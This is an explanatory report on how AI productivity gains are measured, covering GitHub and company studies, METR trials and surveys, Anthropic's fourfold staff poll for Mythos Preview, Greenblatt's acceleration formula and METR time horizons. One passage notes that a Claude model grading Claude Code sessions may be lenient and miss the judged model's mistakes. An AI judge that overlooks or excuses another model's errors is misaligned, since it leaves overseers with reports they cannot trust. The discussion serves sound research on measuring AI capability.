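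The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so developers did not meet the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days account for at most a fifth of the gain. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, and the rest of the gain came with continued use. The heaviest users roughly tripled their output within nine months while light users gained nothing, although very productive people may simply use AI more.

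AI raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022. In older ones the gain was only 12% and not statistically significant. METR's programmers also worked on old code, so the age of the code, rather than the models, may explain part of the disagreement between METR's slowdown and the gains elsewhere.

The share of changes that developers later reverted, or undid, did not rise. Reverts per developer rose by a factor of about 1.4, but pull requests rose faster. People were also checking changes less closely. Pull requests per reviewer doubled, the share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. AI reviewers filled much of the gap. Somebody has to notice a fault before reverting it, so the flat revert rate is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality but weak evidence about slow damage.

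He and colleagues consider the company close to a best case because it paid for unlimited AI and had many new projects. At Microsoft, a much larger employer, Murphy-Hill and colleagues estimate that engineers who started using command-line agents in early 2026 merged about 24% more pull requests than they otherwise would have. The gain lasted throughout the four months of data.

### From code written to software used

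Developers can open more pull requests without producing more software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website for storing and sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people were using AI privately. Tools that complete lines of code raised commits (saved sets of changes) by 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the increase to 140%, and adding agents that work unattended brought it to 180%.

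The increase shrinks at each stage between writing code and publishing it. With all three kinds of tool, developers produced 17.3 times as many lines of code, 2.8 times as many commits, 2.5 times as many pull requests and 1.3 times as many releases, the numbered versions that people can install. Demirer and colleagues also examined four app marketplaces. The number of new apps rose overall, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase in any of the four marketplaces.

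Their explanation is that AI speeds up some stages while people remain the bottleneck at others. They model output at each stage as a combination of what arrives from the stage before, *X*, and human effort, *H*, and estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. If both count equally, a stage with that elasticity produces

*Y* = (½*X*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

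If *X* = *H* = 1, then *Y* = 1. If AI multiplies *X* by 2.8 and human effort stays the same, *Y* rises to only 1.24. Even with unlimited *X*, *Y* can't rise above 1.26. The equal weights are only illustrative, and real software passes through several such stages, but the ceiling explains how a large improvement in coding can barely change the number of releases.

Other data fit this account. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) used records from 718 firms and found that coding assistants and agents raised coding productivity more than output. At firms that adopted agents, reviews took longer and more changes needed revision. A study by He and colleagues also found slower reviews of AI-written changes, but no more rounds of revision. It covered only one company, which was increasingly letting software approve changes, so Chen and Stratton's larger sample is probably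 a better guide to other firms.

The small increase in releases is evidence about AI's economic effects in 2026. It is much weaker evidence about what the models can do, because code from a better model would also have to wait for human review.

### Sessions that Claude judged successful

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives a more direct measure of handing over work. It reports how often staff sessions with Claude Code succeeded, by task difficulty. On the most open-ended tasks, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026. That was a rise of 50 percentage points in six months, which implies a rate of about 26% in November 2025.

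In one such task, a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computers and little more than some text about the problem. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the cause, then confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic says it would normally have taken two to three days.

A session counted as a success if Claude had clearly done what the user wanted without needing correction. This is stricter than Ho's standard in one way, because he allowed two rounds of comments. But a Claude model judged the sessions, and it may have been as lenient as the model METR used to judge its own staff's sessions. It may also have missed the same kinds of mistakes as the model it was judging. These judging errors could make the 76% too high, but they would explain a rise of 50 points only if they had grown considerably over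 the same six months.

The mix of tasks could also have changed. Engineers choose what to give Claude, and Anthropic notes that shifts in workload can move the success rate in the short term. The rate would rise even with the same model if engineers learned which open-ended problems Claude handles well, and it would understate the model's improvement if they started giving Claude harder ones. Anthropic could separate these effects from improvement in the model by giving old and new models the same saved tasks.

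Anthropic took 129 moments from early 2026 at which a researcher had gone down a wrong path, showed models the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. A Claude model that could see how the session ended preferred Opus 4.5's suggestion to the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and the later Mythos Preview's suggestion 64% of the time. The results compare the two models on the same material, but they don't show that Claude has better judgement than the researchers, because Anthropic picked moments when the researchers had chosen badly.

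Anthropic also reports that a typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. The GitHub data help explain why, since lines of code rose far more there than any other measure.

METR, an outside team, spent 11 weeks investigating whether AI assistance was speeding up Anthropic's research. It found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic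 redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

### Why uplift is a poor measure of ability

Suppose a task takes *h* hours by hand. With AI, the person spends *c* hours writing instructions and checking the result, and the output is usable with probability *p*. If it isn't, the person does the whole task by hand. The expected time with AI is then

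*c* + (1 − *p*) × *h*

so AI saves time only if *c* is smaller than *p* × *h*. Take a two-hour task on which the model succeeds half the time. If prompting and checking take 12 minutes, the expected time is 1.2 hours, a saving of 40%. If they take 72 minutes, because the code is intricate and a mistake would be costly, the expected time is 2.2 hours and AI makes the person 10% slower. The model is equally capable in both cases.

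This is roughly how Claude 3.7 Sonnet could write the core of a change by itself while similar tools slowed METR's programmers down. When *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) asked users of coding agents how they had lost time, 49% of the 67 substantive answers mentioned wrong or low-quality output. Problems unrelated to the model's ability, such as trouble with set-up, passwords, outages or usage limits, came up in 24%. Checking came up in 18%, and some people said that it could take more time than the AI had saved.

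AI can help a great deal without being able to do the job, because failed output can still be useful and people don't always use AI to hand over whole tasks. The formula leaves out both possibilities. *Generative AI at Work* studied 5,172 customer support agents as their employer introduced an AI assistant in stages. With the assistant, agents resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. Novices improved in both speed and quality, while the most skilled agents got slightly faster but their quality fell slightly. The assistant produced the average gain without having to handle a customer by itself. Similarly, a tool that completes lines of code can raise the number of commits by 40% even though it couldn't do a whole project.

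Uplift can hold steady while models improve rapidly. He and colleagues found no significant extra gain among AI users after the releases of Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Their estimates were imprecise because few developers were still working without AI by then, and they would have missed improvements that reached everyone at once. Yet much of Anthropic's jump in successful open-ended sessions happened during the same months. Someone who used uplift at that company to track the models could have missed the whole improvement.

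An uplift figure is a good measure of how much a particular group gained with the tools and habits it had. It supports a claim about capability only when the model changes while the user and the way the work is checked stay the same. METR's pilot comes close to meeting this condition, as does a person who repeats a failed attempt under the same rules.

### Why trials arrive late

The laboratory trial ended in August 2025, and the researchers published its results in February 2026. Anthropic estimates that models' time horizons have recently doubled about every four months. At that pace, horizons would have grown by a factor of 2^(6/4), or about 2.8, in those six months. The office trial began in September 2023, and its results appeared in April 2025. METR published its first trial faster, within about a month of the last data, but a participant still expected the result to be out of date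 by the autumn.

Some of the delay is hard to avoid. Researchers have to recruit people, wait for them to do the work, then mark and analyse the results. If a better model comes out halfway through, researchers can either keep using the old one, which makes the result less relevant, or switch and no longer know which model they are measuring.

METR would have needed about four times as many tasks to halve the width of its confidence interval, because the width shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of tasks. That would be nearly 1,000 tasks of two hours each, or about $300,000 in pay at $150 an hour.

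Shorter trials would help, and some researchers are trying them. *Experimental Evidence of Agentic AI at Work*, a study led from Harvard Business School, is registered to compare different kinds of AI agents in a large company from 17 to 27 February 2026. But a short trial tests a new model on people who haven't yet learned to work with it. A ten-day trial would have missed most of the gain that He and colleagues measured, which came only as developers kept using AI.

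Company records avoid some of the delay, since the data accumulate anyway. He et al. published in July 2026 with figures up to April. Keeping the task fixed, as METR did in its pilot, also saves time. Claude Fable 5.2 was already out when the results for Fable 5 appeared, but METR can give the same script to new participants with the newer model and compare them with the earlier groups, provided the new participants are similarly skilled and haven't seen the solution.

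## Reading estimates of time saved and value added

Asking people how much AI helps them is far quicker than running a trial. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic gave its staff an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model it later decided not to release to the general public. Six weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reported that technical staff estimated they were, on average, about four times as productive with it as with no AI.

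A reported fourfold gain from AI could mean that staff finish the tasks they did before AI in a quarter of the time, that the tasks they do now would take four times as long by hand, or that their work has become four times as valuable. One person can truthfully give a different number for each. A forecaster mostly needs the last number, which is also the hardest to estimate.

### Old tasks, new tasks and value

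METR's early-2025 trial gave at best a rough estimate of old-task uplift. The programmers already had access to AI when they listed their tasks, and METR thinks the lists may fall somewhere between the work they would have chosen without AI and the work they would have chosen with it. People who are asked how much time AI saves them probably think of this week's work instead. *New-task uplift* is how many times longer the tasks a person now does with AI would take without it. *Value uplift* is how many times more valuable the person's total output is with AI than without it. METR showed that, under some simplifying assumptions,

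old-task uplift ≤ value uplift ≤ new-task uplift

Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, give formulas for the two kinds that depend only on time. For each task, let *a* be the hours it takes without AI and *b* the hours it takes with AI. Let *m* be how much of the task the person did before AI, and *n* how much they do now. Adding up over all tasks,

old-task uplift = Σ(*a* × *m*) / Σ(*b* × *m*)

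new-task uplift = Σ(*a* × *n*) / Σ(*b* × *n*)

Suppose a programmer spends four hours a day coding and four writing documentation, and AI halves the time that coding takes. She could now do her old day's work in six hours. But because coding is faster, she does more of it, and spends six hours coding and two on documentation. That much coding would take her 12 hours without AI.

| | Hours by hand | Hours with AI | Uplift |
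|---|---|---|---|
| Her old day's tasks | 4 + 4 = 8 | 2 + 4 = 6 | 8/6 = 1.33 |
| Her new day's tasks | 12 + 2 = 14 | 6 + 2 = 8 | 14/8 = 1.75 |

Her value uplift lies between 1.33 and 1.75. With AI, she could have kept her old mix of tasks and done 8/6 as much of everything. She preferred a new mix, so her new output must be worth at least 1.33 times her old output. Before AI, she could have done the new mix with 8/14 as much of everything. She preferred the old mix, so her old output was worth at least 8/14 of her new output, which means the new output is worth at most 1.75 times the old.

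The exact figure depends on how well extra code makes up for missing documentation. A standard economic model fitted to her choices gives about 1.5. The range widens when AI speeds up one task a lot. In another of METR's examples, a pull request takes one hour instead of five, while a document still takes one hour. Old-task uplift is 1.67, value uplift is 2.24 and new-task uplift is 3.

The argument depends on the assumptions that doing twice as much of everything is worth twice as much, and that people divide their time in the most valuable way, knowing how much AI helps with each task. If people misjudge how much AI helps, the order can reverse. Suppose AI makes coding take 25% longer, but the programmer believes it helps, as those in METR's trial did, and moves to six hours of coding anyway. Her old-task uplift is 8/9, or 0.89. In six hours she does only 4.8 hours' worth of coding, so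 her new-task uplift is 6.8/8, or 0.85. METR also notes that people may use AI now to learn it for later, and that there is no standard way to divide a working day into tasks.

### Jobs that people do only because AI made them cheap

New-task uplift can exceed value uplift by any amount. Cunningham and Whitfill use "Cadillac tasks" to mean jobs that people would never have done by hand but now do often because AI has made them quick. One of the two began building personal apps once Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working one on the first attempt. An app that would have taken him months now took minutes, which felt like a huge gain. But he had built almost no apps before, which suggests that they were not worth much to him.

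METR's example is a website that would take 30 times as long to build without AI. Someone who spends four hours of a 40-hour week on it, and gets no help from AI with anything else, would need 36 + 120 = 156 hours to do the same week's work by hand. Her new-task uplift is 156/40, or 3.9. If she would have spent no more than a day building the site by hand, it is worth at most eight hours of her ordinary work, and her value uplift is at most (36 + 8)/40, or 1.1.

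The same caution applies to an example from Anthropic. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Anthropic presents this as work that would not have happened otherwise, so the four years are only an estimate of how long the fixes would have taken by hand. The value of the fixes depends on how much trouble the errors were causing.

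People can also shift towards AI-friendly work within a single kind of task. Tamkin and McCrory (2025) estimate that the Claude chatbot raises productivity by roughly 17% overall, based on findings that people regularly use it for tasks that account for about 11% of wages and an estimate that it cuts the time these take by 80%. Although they weighted tasks by how much people did of each before AI, which makes the result look like a lower bound, METR thinks it is more likely to be too high, because the 80% comes from the particular jobs that people brought to Claude. A translator might save 80% on the paragraphs she pastes into a chat and much less on the rest of her work, but the calculation applies the 80% to all her translation.

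### What technical workers reported

METR tried to separate speed from value in its survey of 349 technical workers, which ran from February to April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. For value, the medians were between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. METR had expected an even larger gap between speed and value, because it thought many people were using AI for jobs like the website.

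METR asked about value in three ways: how long equally valuable work would have taken respondents without AI, what fraction of the value they would have delivered without it, and how many copies of themselves, working without AI, their team would need to replace them. The first two answers should nearly match, since someone who would have needed two months to do one month's work would have delivered about half the value in one month. The answers differed noticeably. METR also expected higher numbers for copies, since several people have to coordinate, but the answers did not clearly show this.

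Many people evidently can't turn their experience with AI into a reliable number. METR removed ten of the 359 respondents for giving several implausible or contradictory answers, and about two thirds of all respondents raised at least one warning in its checks, though some warnings were for minor problems such as skipping a question. The medians are more trustworthy than any one person's answer, but they won't correct an error that most people share.

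Respondents' median estimate of their value uplift was 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026, and their median forecast for March 2027 was 2.5. The first figure is close to the speedup that programmers in METR's early-2025 trial believed they had, but METR measured a slowdown. The respondents did different work, so they may have been right about themselves, but the programmers' error gives some reason to discount the later figures too.

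About 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so the sample is a weak basis for statements about technical workers in general. METR's own staff gave the lowest answers about value, and they may also have fewer opportunities to switch to work where AI helps enormously.

METR's closer look at the seven people who repeatedly claimed a gain of tenfold or more also suggests exaggeration. Two had public work that did not support their claims, and two others described feats that did not fit METR's sense of what AI agents could do. A fifth did seem to have agents doing an impressive amount of useful work, but METR thought this showed higher speed or output rather than higher value. METR couldn't judge the remaining two. It found no convincing evidence of a tenfold gain in value in any of the seven cases.

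Surveys have generally reported larger gains than field experiments. Part of the difference may be real, because most of the relevant experiments were done in 2024 or earlier and most of the surveys in 2025 or later, when models were much better. The only study METR knows of that collected both kinds of estimate from the same people on the same measure is its own early-2025 trial.

### Estimating hours from transcripts and merged code

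Researchers can use records of people's work instead of asking them for a single number. METR studied transcripts of Claude Code sessions by seven of its technical staff, and the results suggested time savings of between 1.5 and 13 times. To measure the time spent with AI, METR divided each day into ten-minute windows and counted those in which the person had typed at least one message. It counted each window only once, even if the person was running several sessions. METR then used a language model to estimate, from a shortened version of each transcript, how many hours the work would have taken by hand.

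METR checked the model's estimates against 34 human estimates. The model's were usually within a factor of two or three of the human ones, and generally longer. Because the model assessed each transcript separately, its estimates could not account for one session undoing another's progress or retrying something that had failed earlier. METR also asked several staff members how much faster Claude Code had made them on particular days, and all of them gave lower figures than the transcript-based estimates. This is a useful check because people in METR's trial had been too optimistic.

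Even if the estimated hours were correct, they would measure new-task uplift, and only for work done with Claude Code. One part of the check covered eight pull requests by one person, who would not have done 3.5 of them without AI. Those 3.5 made up about 47% of the hours that the eight were estimated to take by hand. This is another reason METR treats the savings as a soft upper bound on the productivity gain. The bound is soft because a person could gain more from AI outside Claude Code, though METR doubts that these seven people did.

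Epoch AI adapted the method to Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, whose code is public. It asked three models how long each merged pull request would have taken an experienced engineer by hand, took the middle estimate, and divided the hours among the days on which the contributor had saved changes for it. Among 41 core contributors, 8.2% of working days in the second quarter of 2026 contained work estimated to take at least 24 hours by hand.

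Epoch AI compares this with 2% a year earlier, but its data for that quarter cover only 101 working days, so the 2% is two days. The next quarter is a better baseline, at 0.7% of 422 days, or three days. By spring 2026 the count was about 69 of 844 days, so the rise doesn't depend on the small first sample.

The size of the share is much less certain than its rise. For the median pull request, the highest of the three estimates was 2.5 times the lowest. If the true times were double the estimates, the share would be 25% rather than 8%, because 25% of days had at least 12 estimated hours. If the models' estimates were too high, the share would be below 8%. An engineer who worked on a change for a week but saved it only once would also appear to have done all the work in one day.

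Epoch AI treats its estimates as an upper bound on time saved, for the same reason as METR. Without AI, the contributors would have built less or something simpler, and would not have spent 24 hours reproducing each day's work by hand. But because the project accepted all of this code, the study is good evidence that engineers using AI can now produce a lot of usable software in one day.

### The fourfold gain at Anthropic

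Anthropic later gave more detail about its staff poll, which surveyed 130 people from its research teams in March 2026. The median respondent estimated that Mythos Preview let them produce around four times as much as they could without any AI. The estimate was for the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway.

The last condition excludes projects that people took on only because of AI, so the answers should be closer to old-task uplift than an ordinary estimate of time saved would be. If respondents had followed it exactly, and had been right, four would be a lower bound on their value uplift. But people can still run extra analyses or build tools within the same project that they would have skipped without AI. METR guesses that respondents to Anthropic's surveys estimate how long their current tasks would take by hand, and so overstate the gain.

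In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt criticised the original claim, partly because outsiders could not tell what Anthropic had asked its staff, how long they had thought about it, or how much the company believed the result. He also doubted that the gain was so large under the definition he considers most useful.

That definition is *serial labour acceleration*, which is how much faster all staff would have to work without AI to make up for losing the AI they now have. A value of four means that Anthropic would be just as well off without AI if its technical staff could do four hours' work in every hour, including meetings, thinking and writing. For a single worker, this is value uplift expressed in time. A fourfold speed-up is worth much more than four times as many staff, because new people have to coordinate and some steps have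 to happen in order. The acceleration can't be inferred from the share of work that AI does. An AI that writes 90% of the code doesn't make a company ten times as fast, because people still have to decide what to build and check the result.

Greenblatt's own estimate for Mythos Preview was about 1.55. He calls this a low-confidence guess, though he thinks Anthropic employees who have considered the question in some detail would also be closer to 1.5 than to 4. If he came to believe the figure was 4, he would expect coding to be automated in about 1.3 years rather than four years, mostly because it would mean models were already more capable than he had thought.

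#### From faster staff to faster progress

Greenblatt also worked out what a true fourfold acceleration would do to AI progress. Let *L* be the serial labour acceleration and *C* the growth in computing power for experiments. He estimates that research then moves faster by a factor of about

*L*^0.55 × *C*^0.45

With *L* = 4 and no extra computing power, this is 4^0.55, or about 2.15. He attributes roughly two thirds of AI progress to research of this kind. The remaining third comes from training models with more computing power, which faster staff don't change. Overall progress would therefore be about 1.75 times as fast (2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3).

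Greenblatt finds exponents as low as 0.3 and as high as 0.7 somewhat plausible, which would make overall progress 1.3 and 2.1 times as fast, respectively. With his preferred exponent and his own estimate of 1.55, progress would be only about 1.2 times as fast.

Anthropic agrees that faster staff don't speed up progress by the same factor, because researchers also need computing power to test ideas. But in the system card, it estimated that uplift would have to be about 40, roughly ten times what it had observed, for AI to double its overall progress. Greenblatt thinks 5.3 would be enough. Anthropic's figure would fit his formula only if the exponent on labour were about 0.25 rather than 0.55. More charitably, he suggests that staff answers mostly reflect a general impression and might reach 40 by the time progress had really doubled. In that case, the poll result of four doesn't measure serial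 labour acceleration.

Anthropic has since moved closer to the critics' view. In a later description of the poll, it said it expected the true uplift in March to be somewhat less than fourfold, because many respondents may not have considered possible biases or the details of the question. It cited METR's finding that developers overestimate how much AI helps. It still found the overall claim plausible and maintained that a significant fraction of its technical staff were doing their core work several times faster. This claim is easier to believe than a fourfold acceleration of the whole company, since core work is only part of what staff do.

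According to the system card, staff several times credited Mythos Preview with a major research contribution of its own in the first weeks of internal use. When Anthropic investigated, it found that each contribution was real but smaller than it had first seemed, or different in kind. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. People may similarly overestimate a new model's effect on their productivity, especially in its first month.

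Later statements about Anthropic's progress don't settle the dispute. In June, the company said it saw no sustained doubling of its pace that it could attribute to AI. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), its August risk report said AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Under Greenblatt's formula, the pace of progress would less than double whether serial labour acceleration was 1.55 or 4.

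METR's investigation in October found a larger effect, but for later models. If the pace of progress had doubled and AI assistance explained 80% of the increase, AI had made progress 1.8 times as fast. By Greenblatt's formula, that requires a serial labour acceleration of about four. This conversion is very rough, because METR's central estimate concerned well-defined tasks, and the ends of its range would give accelerations from 1.2 to almost 9.

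### What eight times as much code implies

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to estimate the same quantity without relying on opinions. He started from Anthropic's report that its engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before 2025. Kwa assumes that research output depends on code and on everything else researchers do, such as thinking and writing, and that people divide their time so as to get the most research done. In his simplest model, if coding took up a share *β* of researchers' time before AI and they now produce *M* times as much code,

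uplift = *M*^*β*

With *M* = 8 and *β* = 0.5, uplift is the square root of 8, or 2.83, assuming AI helps only with code. If AI also made the other work 1.3 times as fast, uplift would be 3.2.

Kwa found that once the amount of code is known, the answer depends little on whether extra code can make up for a lack of other work.

| How well code replaces other work (elasticity) | Coding speed-up per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift |
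|---|---|---|---|
| Poorly (0.5) | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| Moderately (1) | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| Well (2) | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |

If code is a poor replacement for other work, people move their time elsewhere as coding gets faster, so they would produce eight times as much code only if AI made coding enormously faster. That would free a lot of time for other work. If code is a good replacement, they spend most of their day coding, and a much smaller speed-up would explain the same amount of code. The two effects almost cancel out.

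The answer is much more sensitive to *β*, which Kwa sets at 0.5, roughly the median of the values that people he asked found reasonable. If Anthropic's researchers spent 30% of their time coding before AI, uplift would be 8^0.3, or 1.9. Uplift is below 2 whenever *β* is less than a third. Kwa acknowledges that a fuller analysis should vary this share.

Kwa also allows that AI may speed up unimportant code more than important code, which lowers his estimate to between 2.33 and 2.66. A bigger problem is that AI may use more lines to do the same thing. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers who used AI wrote perhaps 1.83 times as many lines per task, though the uncertainty is large. Dividing by that factor leaves 4.4 times as much code and an uplift of about 1.8 to 2.1. Kwa doubts that longer code explains most of the increase, because output per person rose from 2.5 to 8 times the old level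 after AI was already writing most of the code.

People may also write code that adds little to research, because it takes little effort or because they enjoy it. Kwa's examples are a colleague's web interface for watching long agent runs and redoing all of a project's statistics for a single check. With all this in mind, he estimates uplift from coding agents at Anthropic at about 2.5, and says that others at METR disagree.

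One of them, Nate Rush, objects to concluding so much from a single measure. He argues that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the real increase in code is closer to 2.5-fold. In Kwa's simplest model, that gives an uplift of 1.6, almost the same as Greenblatt's guess. Demirer and colleagues found that lines of code on GitHub rose 17.3-fold while releases rose only 1.3-fold, which also supports discounting lines of code heavily, although their users were not AI researchers.

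Anthropic could narrow this disagreement with records it already has. It could take a random sample of merged changes from 2024 and 2026 and have engineers who don't know the dates judge how much each one mattered to the research. It could also report how much time researchers spend coding now and spent before AI. Until then, the volume of code is good evidence that uplift is well above 1, but not that it is above 2.

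### What to ask, and whom

Anthropic found in one staff survey that employees used Claude in 60% of their work and reported a 50% gain in productivity. It used a later staff survey in its February 2026 risk report. METR (2026) reviewed that use and concluded that the results provided little evidence about the level of risk. METR criticized the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them, among other things. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that METR could assess the unpublished questions because Anthropic had shown them to it.

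Better questions would ask separately about each kind of uplift and refer to a definite period:

1. Think of a typical week's tasks before you had AI. How long would they take you with it now?
2. List what you did last week. How long would the same tasks have taken you without AI?
3. Which of last week's tasks would you have skipped without AI, and how many hours by hand would you have been willing to spend on each?
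4. How long would it have taken you, without AI, to produce work as valuable as last month's?
5. If everyone at your company lost AI but worked faster at everything, how much faster would they have to be for the company to be equally well off?

The first, second and fourth answers give old-task, new-task and value uplift, which should be in that order. If they aren't, the interviewer can ask why, and either correct a misunderstanding or find a case where the benefit of using AI doesn't justify the time the person spends on it. The third answer helps explain a large gap between new-task and value uplift.

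Talking a question through with respondents can change a survey's results considerably. In a separate survey of 18 people reported in the Mythos Preview system card, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. Another four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on its scaffold. Anthropic didn't discuss the question with respondents this time, but suspected that doing so would have lowered these numbers, as it had with the previous model.

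METR recommends asking managers, or people who study productivity at the company, about employees' gains. These people see the work of many employees and help decide whether AI is worth paying for. Greenblatt would rather ask employees who understand the definitions in detail and are interested in forecasting, even if they aren't a representative sample. Both suggestions make sense for question 5, which requires a view of the whole company. For the questions about a person's own week, a random sample of staff is better, since managers don't know which tasks their employees would have skipped, and enthusiasts may use AI more than their colleagues.

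Greenblatt would prefer that an outside organisation run such surveys the same way at every AI company, and that senior staff publish their own estimates with reasons. At a minimum, a company should publish the exact questions, the number of people who answered and how long they spent answering. METR found its own survey too long, since many participants complained of fatigue.

METR wants to survey the same people again over time. In March 2027, it could compare the value uplift they report with their median forecast of 2.5. If the figures match, respondents may have a consistent sense of how fast AI is improving for them, though they could still be overestimating its effect by the same factor both times.

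## Benchmarks and judged trials of whole tasks

People who report their own uplift have to imagine how the work would have gone without AI. A test of whole tasks avoids this because the model does the work alone and a person or program checks the result. How closely such a test resembles a job depends on who sets the task, who judges the result and how much information the model has about the work beforehand. More realistic tests usually take more human effort, because people have to read, watch or open everything the model makes.

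Of the tests of whole tasks described here, METR's time horizon is the one forecasters cite most, but it is also the furthest from ordinary work. MIT FutureTech's ratings by workers and OpenAI's GDPval are closer. The Remote Labor Index is closer still, because it uses projects that freelancers have already done for pay. The trial Hong and colleagues ran at Epoch AI is close to an employer handing its own work to AI.

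### How METR computes a time horizon

METR collects tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a program can mark as passed or failed. It pays skilled people to do most of them against the clock, and averages the successful times in a way that gives less weight to one very slow person. METR (2026) describes a suite of about 230 tasks, from one second long to more than 20 hours. Each model attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results. If a task takes people *t* hours, the model's chance of success is

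*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *h* is the time horizon, since *p* is one half when *t* = *h*, and *β* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The same formula gives the task length at which the model reaches any other success rate *p*:

*h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/*β*)

In spring 2025 the best model had a horizon of about an hour at a 50% success rate and about 15 minutes at 80%. These figures correspond to *β* = 1, for which the formula gives a horizon of 60/99 of a minute, or 36 seconds, at 99%. Epoch AI used a similar estimate to help explain why people still write their own emails, most of which take less than an hour. The 36-second figure is only an extrapolation. METR thinks measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 very different tasks of each length, with almost no marking errors.

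A 50% success rate can also mean either that a model always passes half the tasks and always fails the rest, or that it passes each task about half the time. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to GPT-5's horizon, METR found that GPT-5 always passed about a third, always failed another third, and sometimes passed the rest. Someone whose two-hour task fails once can't tell from the horizon whether a second run is worth the money.

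*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure in March 2025, when horizons had been doubling about every seven months. At that pace, horizons would have grown from one hour to a 40-hour working week by about April 2028. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's latest results in November 2026, from a suite that now includes much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can already complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons now double every 3.6 months.

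### Why the longest tasks are hard to measure

The rate of growth is much better established than any one model's horizon. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, but *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. At the time, no task in the suite was longer than 30 hours. In May, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

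METR (2026) had also timed people successfully completing only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the rest. About one estimate in five is wrong by more than a factor of four. These errors tend to make the best models look better than they are, because the tasks listed as longest disproportionately include ones whose length was overestimated. METR roughly estimates that correcting for this would lower the leading models' time horizons by about 30%, but the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%.

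Timing more people would help, but it is expensive. At $75 an hour, the rate Ho assumed for GDPval, one person's attempt at a 40-hour task costs $3,000. METR needs successful attempts, and some people give up, so each successful attempt costs more than that on average.

Because there are so few long tasks, seemingly minor choices can change the result by hours. When METR left out the tasks whose text is public, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on those tasks. METR suspects that Opus 4.6 is simply good at a handful of public tasks that involve making a program faster or a model better.

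The shape of the curve also means that better results can lower a model's estimated horizon. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, which it had not really done, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. A few failures on easy tasks make the fitted curve slope gently, and a gentle slope predicts more successes on very long tasks. Without those failures the curve is steeper, so the 50% horizon falls while the 80% horizon almost doubles, to over two hours.

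*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an independent reanalysis, found that counting people's failed attempts raises models' horizons by 28 to 47%, and that a systematic error as large as the differences between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The post could not test whether METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, which would make hard tasks look too short and could also change the doubling time.

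The other reanalysis, Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), gives reason to doubt that each doubling is the same amount of progress. Across 228 tasks and 26 models, 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. This easy stretch can't explain the growth since spring 2025, because models passed through it before then and difficulty rises almost regularly with task length above 30 minutes.

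A lawyer or an editor can't learn from any of this what the horizon is for her own work. METR mostly builds tasks that models can't do yet but might manage within a year or two, so its choice of tasks depends partly on what models can do. Developers can also train a model on any task a program can mark, which probably helps it more on METR's tasks than on hers. Greenblatt's much longer horizons on software work that is easy to check suggest that the horizon depends on the task even within software.

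### Clerical work on a screen

When METR applied its method to other fields, it found horizons for mathematics similar to those for software, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which a model operates a computer by sight. When Ho tried to have AI move an article from Google Docs to Substack, the longest horizon METR had published was 4 hours 49 minutes, for Claude Opus 4.5. Dividing that by 40 and by 100 gives roughly three to seven minutes, and the transfer takes Ho two hours. The test results therefore already implied the failure, which would probably surprise only people who relied on the headline figure.

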